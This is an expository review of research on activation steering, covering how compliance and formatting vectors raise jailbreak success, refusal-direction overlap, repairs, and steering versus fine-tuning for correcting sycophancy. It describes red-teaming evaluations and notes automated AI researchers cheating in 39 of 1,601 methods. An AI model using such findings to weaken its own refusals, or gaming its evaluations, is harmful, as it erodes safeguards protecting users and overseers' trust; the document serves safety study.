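Steering can accidentally weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. A developer might add a vector to make the model refuse fewer innocent questions or to tidy its output, but the vector also acts when a user asks for something dangerous. Such users often rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Preference training can also raise this rate unintentionally.

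### Vectors for compliance and formatting

*Steering Externalities* (2026), by Xiong, He and colleagues, covers two vectors that a developer might reasonably want, tested on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. To make a compliance vector, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer, and took the direction that separated the two in the activations. The other vector, which makes the model write JSON (a format for structured data), is the average difference between activations on prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON.

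Both vectors did their job on harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% → 6% | 61% → 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% → 0% | 63% → 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% → 1% | 69% → 81% |

The steering vectors also made the models answer more harmful requests. On 400 such requests, without any jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the possible benefit was too small to justify this increase. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%, although formatting has nothing to do with safety.

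Xiong and colleagues then ran an automated attack that rewrites each request in response to the model's replies. The attacker sees only those replies, not the vector. Against Llama 2, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but those tests used only 50 requests. The smallest rise, from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector, was only two extra successes and could be due to chance.

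One explanation is that steering changes the first few words of the answer, where a refusal usually begins, and the rest of the answer depends on those words. For instance, a reply that opens with the bracket of a JSON object has already passed the point where an apology would normally come. When the researchers compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities, the KL divergence was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful prompts.

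### Why ordinary safety checks can miss the damage

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for the extent to which steering changes only its target. They distinguish three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps closely related behaviour that the developer wants to preserve. If the target is needless refusal, this is the refusal of harmful requests.
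- **Robust specificity:** the model keeps that related behaviour even on unusual or adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks.

If the aim is to reduce sycophancy, the control behaviour would be accepting a user's accurate corrections. A robustness test would check that the model still accepts them when, for example, the user sounds unsure.

Goyal and Daumé used five steering methods to reduce needless refusals in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their training data included harmful requests paired with refusals, which gave the methods examples of refusals to preserve. The table shows the results for the difference of averages, the method closest to CAA. The first column of figures gives the share of suspicious-looking but innocent requests that the model answered, and the other two give safety scores out of 100 for the model's answers to harmful requests.

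| Model | Innocent requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The other methods followed the same pattern. Safety on plain harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. Under jailbreaks, it fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. General ability fell significantly only with one method on Qwen. A developer who tested only general abilities and plain harmful requests would have approved most of these settings.

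Qwen's activations suggest a reason. Those for harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the jailbroken ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's activation scores above 1 on some measure of harmfulness. A plain harmful request scores 1.8, and the same request with a jailbreak scores 1.2. If steering lowers every score by 0.4, the model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 1.4, but answers the jailbroken one, which scores 0.8.

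Steering can also weaken behaviours other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered well when given no text, but irrelevant or misleading text caused them to answer wrongly more often than before.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In the example, steering lowers the score because the vector points partly against the direction associated with refusal. Researchers can estimate this direction, *r*, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If *r* has length 1, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes its component along *r* by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert \cos(v, r)$. When $\alpha$ is positive and $\cos(v, r)$ is negative, steering makes refusal less likely, whatever the vector's intended purpose.

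*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with CAA vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. At a coefficient of 1.5, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. (The paper reports these figures as percentages but defines them as differences between two rates.) Without a jailbreak, the changes were mostly smaller than 15 points.

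A behaviour's name did not reliably indicate the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect of a more agreeable model, but steering towards coordination with other AIs lowered it.

Cosine similarity to the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success rose with the coefficient:

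$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

In five of the six models, this slope had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the cosine. A cosine lower by 0.1 was associated with an extra rise of about 19 points per unit of coefficient in Qwen 2.5 32B and about 4 points in Llama 2 7B. Within the Qwen family, the relationship was steeper in larger models, so larger models may be more sensitive to this kind of interference.

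The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no relationship. The correlations also come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, and the statistics for Qwen 3B imply that it had only about nine vectors. The evidence is strong enough to take the explanation seriously, but not to use the cosine as a safety test.

### Vectors that avoid the refusal direction can still do harm

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed the refusal component from vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. This would make the vectors safe if overlap with *r* were the whole explanation. The table gives attack success averaged over these three behaviours and seven conditions (plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak). Its last row shows a repair that removes a different direction, found by training.

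| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors undid 45% of the rise in attack success in Qwen 14B, but less than a sixth of it in the other two models. The resulting vectors are perpendicular to the measured refusal direction, yet attack success remained 9 to 10 points above the unsteered level. A near-zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that a vector is safe.

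Goyal and Daumé's results also support this. One of their five methods makes its direction perpendicular to the one for refusing harmful requests, and safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. According to Xiong and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random directions can break a model's safety. Random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to *r*.

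The likely reason is that *r* is only one of several directions involved in refusal. Li and Kasneci cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues from 2025 that found several independent refusal directions. For example, if the measured direction is (1, 0) but the model's decision to refuse depends on the sum of both coordinates, adding (0, −1) lowers the sum by 1 without changing the measured component. The overlap explanation may therefore be right in general, even though overlap with one estimated direction is a poor test of it.

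The slope can also miss damage, because it compares only the two ends of the range. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering in either direction weakened safety. With one jailbreak, a coefficient of 1.5 raised attack success by 29.9 points, and a coefficient of −1.5 raised it by 23.6. The slope would be only 2.1 points per unit, which looks almost harmless. A developer would correct sycophancy by subtracting a vector. Adding a sycophancy vector generally raises attack success, but subtracting one won't necessarily lower it.

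### Repairing a vector

Li and Kasneci's repair removes a learned direction *u*, of length 1, and then restores the vector's original length:

$$\tilde{v} = v - (u \cdot v)\,u, \qquad v^* = \tilde{v}\, \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{v} \rVert}$$

Training optimises *u* to make the first words of a refusal more likely on harmful prompts. Two constraints limit how much the intended effect may change and how much more often the model may refuse harmless requests. In a test on one vector in Llama, dropping both constraints raised needless refusals by 50 points and reversed the intended effect.

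With the constraints in place, the repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. They also resisted three kinds of jailbreak not used in training. The repair takes 90 to 120 minutes per vector on one high-end GPU and needs a large set of harmful prompts. On borderline innocent requests, the refusal rate rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

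A repair learned from some steering vectors only partly works on another. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a sycophancy vector in Qwen 7B. The original vector had raised attack success by 10.6 points, and the altered one still raised it by 4.7.

It takes less work to include harmful prompts when first computing the vector. In a preliminary test by Xiong and colleagues, a compliance vector made this way damaged safety less than the original did and kept its usefulness. However, Goyal and Daumé also included refusals of harmful requests in their training examples, and this didn't protect their models against jailbreaks.

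### Steering selectively

Steering only where the fault appears should protect refusal too, as long as harmful requests don't trigger it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, provide evidence on this as part of a broader test of how correcting one safety problem affects others. They applied five methods, including CAA, to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured the results on 17 datasets in seven areas. Where the cross-effect matrix lists side effects one by one, they combine them into a single number, entanglement:

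$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{d=1}^{n} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over the *n* datasets outside the area being steered, and *y<sub>d</sub>* is the score on dataset *d*. If steering changes three scores by 0, 0 and 12 points, the entanglement is 6.9, higher than the average change of 4, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Squaring also removes the sign of each change, so gains and losses count equally and a high value shows interference but not necessarily harm.

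Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgement. Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2%. Developers often check a steered model with reasoning benchmarks, which may therefore be among the tests least likely to reveal a safety problem.

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering based on CAST. It generally reduced entanglement compared with steering every prompt, without making the correction less effective. But when they steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text in its prompt, the model became partly jailbroken and much more biased, even with the condition in place.

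Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make the decision separately for each token. They worked with larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, whose system prompts told them to be dishonest or dismissive. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies both a steering direction and a boundary along it. The methods leave tokens on the good side of the boundary alone. One method moves every other token to a fixed target, while the other reflects it across the boundary. For a boundary at 0, a target of 2.5 and an ordinary vector of length 3, the positions along the direction would change as follows:

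| Method | Token at −3 | Token at −0.5 | Token at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Move to target | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Reflect | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

On Llama, all three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. At the best layers, honesty scores reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores about 71 to 78, with coherence between 87 and 95. The methods differed mainly in their side effects. Ordinary steering reduced general capability the most and made long conversations repetitive. The selective methods caused much less repetition. Reflection preserved capabilities best. Moving tokens to a target did nearly as well, but it reduced capability somewhat when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty.

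These experiments tested steering towards honesty and compassion, so they don't show whether selective steering would protect refusal. Reducing needless refusals is probably harder, because the gate would have to apply steering to innocent requests but not harmful ones, and Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak makes their activations look alike.

### Testing the steered model

A safety evaluation of the original model provides little evidence about the safety of the steered one. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and testing the model with and without it before release. Developers should repeat the tests whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes.

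Those tests have to include jailbreaks, since plain harmful requests missed most of the damage that Goyal and Daumé found. An attack that adapts to a model's replies should start from scratch against the steered model, because prompts developed against the original may miss new weaknesses. The tests also need harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

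A steered model's attack success rate should be compared with that of the same model before steering. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, steering made attacks on Llama 3.1 8B about eight times as likely to succeed. The resulting success rate of 12.5% was still about half that of unsteered Qwen 7B, so comparing the two models could hide the increase.

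## Which method corrects better when both use the same examples

A developer who has contrastive pairs for correcting sycophancy can train a model on them or use them to compute a steering vector. Direct experimental comparisons of the two methods have produced conflicting results. Supporters of each method give general reasons to expect fewer side effects from it, but most of those reasons are only partly true.

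### The case for steering

Steering would be the gentler correction if the behaviour lay along one direction in the model's activations, leaving the weights unchanged also preserved the model's abilities, the developer could undo the change at once, and a few examples were enough.

Sycophancy may not have a direction of its own. Subtracting a vector nearly eliminated it from Llama 2's free-text answers, but Abdullaev and colleagues could hardly change it in Gemma 2 9B. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters shift when a user objects without giving a reason, and how they shift when the model receives real evidence. The two average shifts point in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84. At a similarity of 0.6, moving an activation back by 1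 along the first direction also moves it back by 0.6 along the second. Steering a model against giving in to such objections would therefore also make it less open to evidence.

Unchanged weights don't guarantee unchanged abilities. Raj's vectors lowered scores on school mathematics, and those of Ong and colleagues changed dozens of other behaviours. The line between weights and activations is also thinner than it sounds. Suppose the next step in the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *b*, called a bias. As Cui and Chen point out in *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), steering then gives

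$$W(h + \alpha v) + b = Wh + (b + \alpha W v)$$

A steered model computes exactly the same thing as an unsteered model with a different bias term. Steering does guarantee that the original model returns when the developer switches the vector off.

Steering is easy to undo, but a developer can also undo training that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Cui and Chen put a steering vector at under 10 kilobytes, so a developer can store many and switch between them. The LoRA matrices take about 50 megabytes, which is far more but still manageable.

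The claim that steering needs few examples is also fairly well supported. Cui and Chen computed vectors from between 12 and 2,400 examples, and accuracy rose only moderately with more data. However, the developer needs further examples to choose the layer and the coefficient. A small set is also more likely to contain an accidental imbalance, for instance in the answer letters.

### The case for training

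A fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas training changes how the model processes each prompt. Training could therefore teach a model to resist unsupported objections and still accept evidence. To test this, Ma and colleagues had models answer a question, then gave them either a wrong suggestion from the user or a note containing evidence for the right answer. They measured the yielding rate, which is the share of right answers the model abandons after a wrong suggestion, and the updating rate, which is the share of wrong answers it corrects after seeing the evidence.

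The DPO pairs came from each model's own behaviour on four datasets. Pairs that trained the model to hold its position reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, the model also corrected fewer of its errors when given at least one of the two forms of evidence tested, a reference note or the user's own claim. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 points and updating from a reference note fell by 53.7.

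When Ma and colleagues added pairs that taught the model to accept evidence, both rates improved in 9 of the 16 combinations. Training can therefore teach a model when to apply a correction, but it needs examples where the correction applies and examples where it doesn't, and even then it often fails.

Training adds no computation at run time, which its supporters also count as an advantage, but plain steering adds none either if the developer builds the vector into a bias, as Turner observes. Only methods that decide when to steer need extra computation. Steering is also faster to set up. Cui and Chen's whole procedure, including the search for a layer and a strength, takes about 100 seconds.

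A developer can test a trained model once and then freeze it, and can do the same with a steered model if nobody changes its vector, layer or coefficient. Training has an advantage in testing only if people can adjust the steering coefficient after release, because each setting is in effect a different model and needs its own test.

### The 2023 dispute over Llama 2

An early direct comparison grew out of an argument about sycophancy. Turner thought steering had reduced it beyond what Meta's fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, guessed that Meta hadn't trained against obvious sycophancy and that such training would eliminate it.

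Panickssery and colleagues then used the same multiple-choice pairs for both steering and fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B Chat. They computed a sycophancy vector for layer 15. Separately, they fine-tuned only that layer, using SFT to make either the sycophantic or the non-sycophantic answer letter more likely. The fine-tuned models chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of free-text answers that Claude 2 judged sycophantic.

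| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Turner concluded that steering had beaten fine-tuning on the same data. This was true for making the model more sycophantic, where the vector raised the rate to 22% and fine-tuning only to 12.5%. But the argument had been about making it less sycophantic, and there the two methods reached 1% and 2%. Commenters said that Greenblatt had been right. Turner agreed that Greenblatt's original comment concerned only reduction, and edited the post so that it no longer singled him out. He stood by his own prediction that the benefits of the two methods would add up. The experiment couldn't test this for reducing sycophancy, because either method alone brought the rate close to zero. Turner offered to repeat it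 on harder questions, but the discussion ended without a result.

Critics also objected that training on a single letter is an unnatural way to change free-text answers, and that DPO on the pairs might do better. The letters do put SFT at a disadvantage. SFT weights a two-option question by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the intended letter. If *p* is 0.95 on one question and 0.5 on another, the second counts ten times as much as the first. Once the model always picks the intended letter, it learns nothing more. CAA weights both questions equally, and the activations after the two letters can still differ when the model is certain of its choice. One commenter suggested reweighting the SFT examples, which might have given SFT part of CAA's advantage.

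The comparison with prompting was also weak, because the prompts contained example answers but no request to avoid sycophancy. One of the researchers agreed that better prompts were needed. The experiment therefore shows that both methods can remove easy sycophancy and that, when the aim was to increase sycophancy, a steering vector generalised from answer letters to free text better than SFT did.

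### Adding a concept to a model's answers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) later compared the methods on a larger scale in *AxBench*. They tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers to other instructions.

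The overall score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's scores (0, 1 or 2) for the concept, relevance and fluency. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (a trained edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| SFT of all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
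| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Training beat the simple vector easily, but how a developer finds a change seems to matter at least as much as whether it is made to weights or activations. LoReFT acts on activations and came second. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of averages, and at one layer of the smaller model it almost equalled LoRA (0.633 against 0.637).

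The design also puts the simple vector at a disadvantage, because the answers with and without the concept came from different instructions, so differences in topic didn't cancel as they do in CAA. On the other hand, steering methods could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept, while the fine-tuned models had no such setting and learned only from the answers that contained the concept.

Better vectors have since narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose sparse autoencoder features and nearly matched LoRA on this benchmark. The filtered vectors of Xenos and colleagues scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the plain difference of averages. Prompting still did best on AxBench, but their method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

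Other recent evidence favours prompting. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering could match prompting only on very general requests, and it fell further behind as requests became more specific. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also compares side effects. On both models tested, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. These results make an instruction a necessary baseline, even though instructions against flattery can make a model dismiss good information. The results don't show which method is best at removing a fault, because that is a different task from adding a topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to an answer.

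### Training a character into a model

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared preference training with steering and system prompts on a task closer to behavioural correction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one and one that tells hard truths. For DPO, a larger model (GLM 4.5 Air) wrote the preferred answers in character, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without any instructions. The loss included a KL penalty and an SFT term. The trained model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character, which served as data for a round of SFT.

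One experiment tested how firmly each method had established a character. The models were told to drop any role-play, and a classifier guessed the character from their answers. The trained models kept their characters best on average. System prompts often failed, while steering worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

A judge model also compared the answers for coherence, and preferred the trained models' answers to the steered models' in 78.4% of comparisons for Llama, 94.4% for Qwen and 82.1% for Gemma. In one answer, Llama steered to be sarcastic wrote in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the preferred answers for DPO, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues also found the steering strength hard to tune, and a lower strength might have made the answers more coherent but the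 character weaker.

They report little or no loss of general ability for characters that weren't meant to be harmful. Most of the benchmark scores support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the truth-telling character and to 47.4% with a loving one. These drops are too large to be sampling error. The benchmark results cover the models before and after training but not the steered models, so they don't show which method reduced general ability less.

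### Correcting a model with its own errors

Cui and Chen obtained better results for steering. Their method runs a model on multiple-choice questions and computes a vector from its answers. In one version, each contrastive pair contains a question the model got wrong, once with the right answer and once with the model's own wrong answer. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks.

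The versions based on the model's own answers raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 points on tests of social bias and 5.2 points on moral judgement. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, one model improved by 2.6 to 7.2 points, while the other two gained little or nothing. We would expect this pattern if steering changes which answer a model prefers without giving it new information.

The average gain across sycophancy and TruthfulQA was 34.8 points, but the sycophancy results should be treated with caution. In the example question, a liberal politician asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights, and the answer marked correct is "Nothing at all". A model can score well on such questions by contradicting the user. The figures also conflict, because one model starts at 54% and gains 51 points, which would take it above 100%.

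The sycophancy vectors also lowered MMLU scores by 13 to 38 points, depending on the model and the version of the method. Cui and Chen attribute this to steering strengths of up to 32, which their search chose for accuracy on the target task. When they capped the strength at 5, the sycophancy and TruthfulQA vectors still lowered scores by an average of 9 points. They recommend using a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for other tasks.

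Cui and Chen also compared steering with SFT on TruthfulQA, using Vicuna 7B and a version that someone else had fine-tuned on that benchmark. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 9 points, and the original model with steering scored 14 to 22 points higher than the fine-tuned version. Because they didn't control the fine-tuned model's training data or settings, this is weak evidence about SFT in general, and they don't claim otherwise.

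*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it gave steering and LoRA the same number of TruthfulQA examples on Llama 3.1 8B. Its main steering method, SKOP, shifts the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier text, with a projection meant to limit the disturbance. Steering affected the target behaviour much more than LoRA did at every sample size. As the number of examples grew, LoRA's average score on four general benchmarks fell steadily, while SKOP's stayed close to the original model's. This is good evidence for steering when data are scarce. But LoRA doesn't have to cause this damage, as Maiya and colleagues mostly saw small losses when they used it with far more data and a penalty on drift.

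An experiment on image and video generators suggests that the better method may depend on what the model has to learn. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors with a LoRA of the same size, fitted to the same samples for the same number of updates. The LoRA reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning no detectably better than the steering vectors on three models, and did worse on a fourth. But it was better at reproducing the effect of supervised training on pictures of particular people and objects. A fixed shift may be enough to bring out what a model can already do, while new content requires a change that depends on the input. Correcting sycophancy is closer to bringing out an existing ability, but language models may behave differently from image and video generators.

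### Resisting pressure while accepting evidence

Ma and colleagues also steered their four models, this time only on TruthfulQA. To protect updating, they removed the part of the yielding vector that lay along the updating vector, and vice versa. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, each vector keeps 80% of its length. With this change, the number of settings that raised updating without raising yielding increased from 5 to 10 out of 36. The table compares each model's best steering setting with DPO on both kinds of pair. Figures are changes in percentage points, and updating is measured with evidence given as a reference note.

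| Model | Yielding, DPO | Yielding, steering | Updating, DPO | Updating, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −20.8 | −9.4 | +11.9 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −21.8 | −4.4 | +14.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −8.1 | −10.3 | +2.1 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +17.5 | 0.0 | +6.9 | +1.3 |

DPO did better on both Llama models and steering did better on Gemma. On Qwen, which gave in least often before any correction, DPO made the problem worse and steering had almost no effect. The steering figures are the best from a range of settings, so they probably overstate how well steering works. Ma and colleagues also scored the steered models from answer probabilities, which may make the two sets of results harder to compare. Still, this is the most relevant evidence for a developer correcting sycophancy, and neither method did consistently better.

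### What a fair comparison needs

None of these studies compared the two methods' side effects at settings where both had the same effect on the target behaviour. A method can therefore appear to have fewer side effects because it changed the target behaviour less. Suppose steering lowers a model's sycophancy rate from 40% to 20% and its score on a general benchmark by 1 point, while training lowers the sycophancy rate to 5% and the score by 3 points. If the effect of steering is proportional to the coefficient, reaching 5% requires a coefficient 1.75 times as large. If the benchmark loss grows with the square of the coefficient, as the KL divergence does for small coefficients, steering would then lower the score by about 3.1 points, roughly the same as training.

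A researcher can match the two methods' effects by saving several training checkpoints, trying several steering coefficients, and picking a checkpoint and a coefficient that give the same sycophancy rate on new questions. The researcher should measure that rate on free-form answers, since a change in multiple-choice answers may not carry over to ordinary conversation. If a judge model scores the answers, it shouldn't be one that wrote the training data.

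Both methods should start from the same pairs, including some in which the user is right. The DPO experiment in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes two pairs from each trivia question, one in which the user's opinion is wrong and one in which it is right. It also includes a sham run with the same prompts but with the preferred and rejected answers randomly shuffled. Any change that also appears in the sham run can't come from the preferences. For steering, the equivalent control is a vector computed from pairs whose sides have been randomly swapped.

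Both methods also need a proper search for their settings, because a comparison that tunes one carefully and runs the other with default settings mostly measures the tuning. For training, the settings include the learning rate, the number of passes and the strength of any penalty on drift. For steering, they include the layer, the coefficient and the token positions. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering every token can spoil the text whatever the coefficient, and propose steering only a few prompt tokens.

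Finally, both corrected models should be tested for the same side effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends that evaluations of steering measure the target behaviour at different steering strengths, general abilities, and the behaviours that should stay the same. For sycophancy, those behaviours include accepting good evidence and refusing harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks.

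## Using steering to make training data or to guide training

A developer can combine steering with training. A steering vector can help produce the training data, or it can be applied during training and removed before release. The corrected model then runs without a vector, so steering doesn't alter its activations on unrelated requests. The table lists three such combinations and a fourth method that applies the arithmetic of steering to the model's weights instead of its activations.

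| Combination | What the developer changes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Steered training data | Subtracts the fault's vector while the model writes answers | The unsteered model trains on those answers |
| Preventative steering | Adds the fault's vector while the model trains | The developer removes the vector |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) | Deletes the fault's direction from the activations while the model trains | The developer stops deleting it |
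| Weight subtraction | Trains one copy on the corrected answers and another on the wrong ones | The developer adds the difference between their weights to the original model |

### Training a model on its own steered answers

The developer computes a sycophancy vector, for example with CAA, then has the model answer prompts that contain a false belief while subtracting the vector from its activations. The developer discards answers that are wrong or incoherent, then trains the model, without steering, to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

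Filtering could produce such data without steering, but it wastes many attempts when the fault is strong. If a model resists a false belief in 2% of its attempts, the developer needs about 50 attempts for each usable answer. Steering that raises the share to 40% reduces this to 2.5. A more common way to get the same effect is to tell the model not to flatter, then delete this instruction before training.

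A model trained on steered answers also learns any side effects of steering that show up in them. Ong and colleagues found that steering mostly changes how much a model elaborates. If subtracting the sycophancy vector makes every answer terser, the trained model will learn terseness along with honesty, and filtering only for correctness won't prevent this. Steered answers are also less typical of the unsteered model, so training on them may protect less against forgetting than training on on-policy data.

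A steered model can supply probabilities as well as written answers. In self-distillation, the teacher can be a steered copy of the model, instead of a copy that has seen a demonstration, and the student is the unsteered model. One form of the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where *y<sub><t</sub>* is the part of the answer before token *t*. Suppose the answer has reached "The capital of France is", and the student gives London a probability of 60% where the teacher gives it 10%. Training moves the student's figure towards 10% and adjusts its probability for every other token too. A written answer would show the student only one token at that position.

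Results from one steering setup may not carry over to another. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 settings that affect the outcome, from how the contrastive pairs are built to the form of the intervention, and holds 12 of them constant to keep the experiment manageable.

### Automated researchers that chose steering

Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, released in August 2026, contains the most extensive test of steered training data. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, and submitted its code to a monitor for approval. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received the scores, and tried again. The agents could not use answers written by themselves or by any stronger model. They proposed 1,601 methods across ten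 faults. The researchers found cheating in 39, none of which became a reported result.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. For example, a method that raises a model's result from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across all the benchmarks for a fault, so a method has to improve every benchmark. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking.

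On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its own non-sycophantic answers. In the main run, 74% also used steering. Most of these, including the winning method, pushed the model's activations away from the sycophantic direction to create a better teacher, then trained the unsteered model to match it. In its summary of the study, Anthropic contrasts this with standard approaches based on prompting and describes the result as cleaner training examples.

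Chen and colleagues didn't compare a steered teacher directly with a prompted one. The closest evidence comes from repeating the search with some techniques forbidden. The table shows how much of the gap the best method in each run closed, overall and on two of the three benchmarks. One tests whether the model's feedback on a text depends on the user's opinion of that text. The other, AITA, uses posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

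| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | AITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, with any permitted data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT, with unaltered public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT and a KL term, with any permitted data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any technique, including steering | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the KL term. Lifting the remaining restrictions added another 7.7 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to steering. But lifting them also allowed preference optimization, reinforcement learning and weight merging, so some of the gain may have come from those methods.

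The difference could also be luck, because each row is a single run. In another experiment on the same fault and model, the researchers changed the agents' working conditions. After 150 methods, the ordinary setup had closed 23.3% of the gap, and a setup without internet access 29.4%. They warn that results varied more between repeated runs under the same conditions than between conditions.

The third benchmark tests whether a model's answer to a question changes when the user suggests one, as in the London example. Chen and colleagues don't report its scores for these runs, but we can calculate them from the geometric mean. The run with steering and the run with only a KL term both score about 8%, so steering doesn't seem to have helped the model resist false beliefs about facts.

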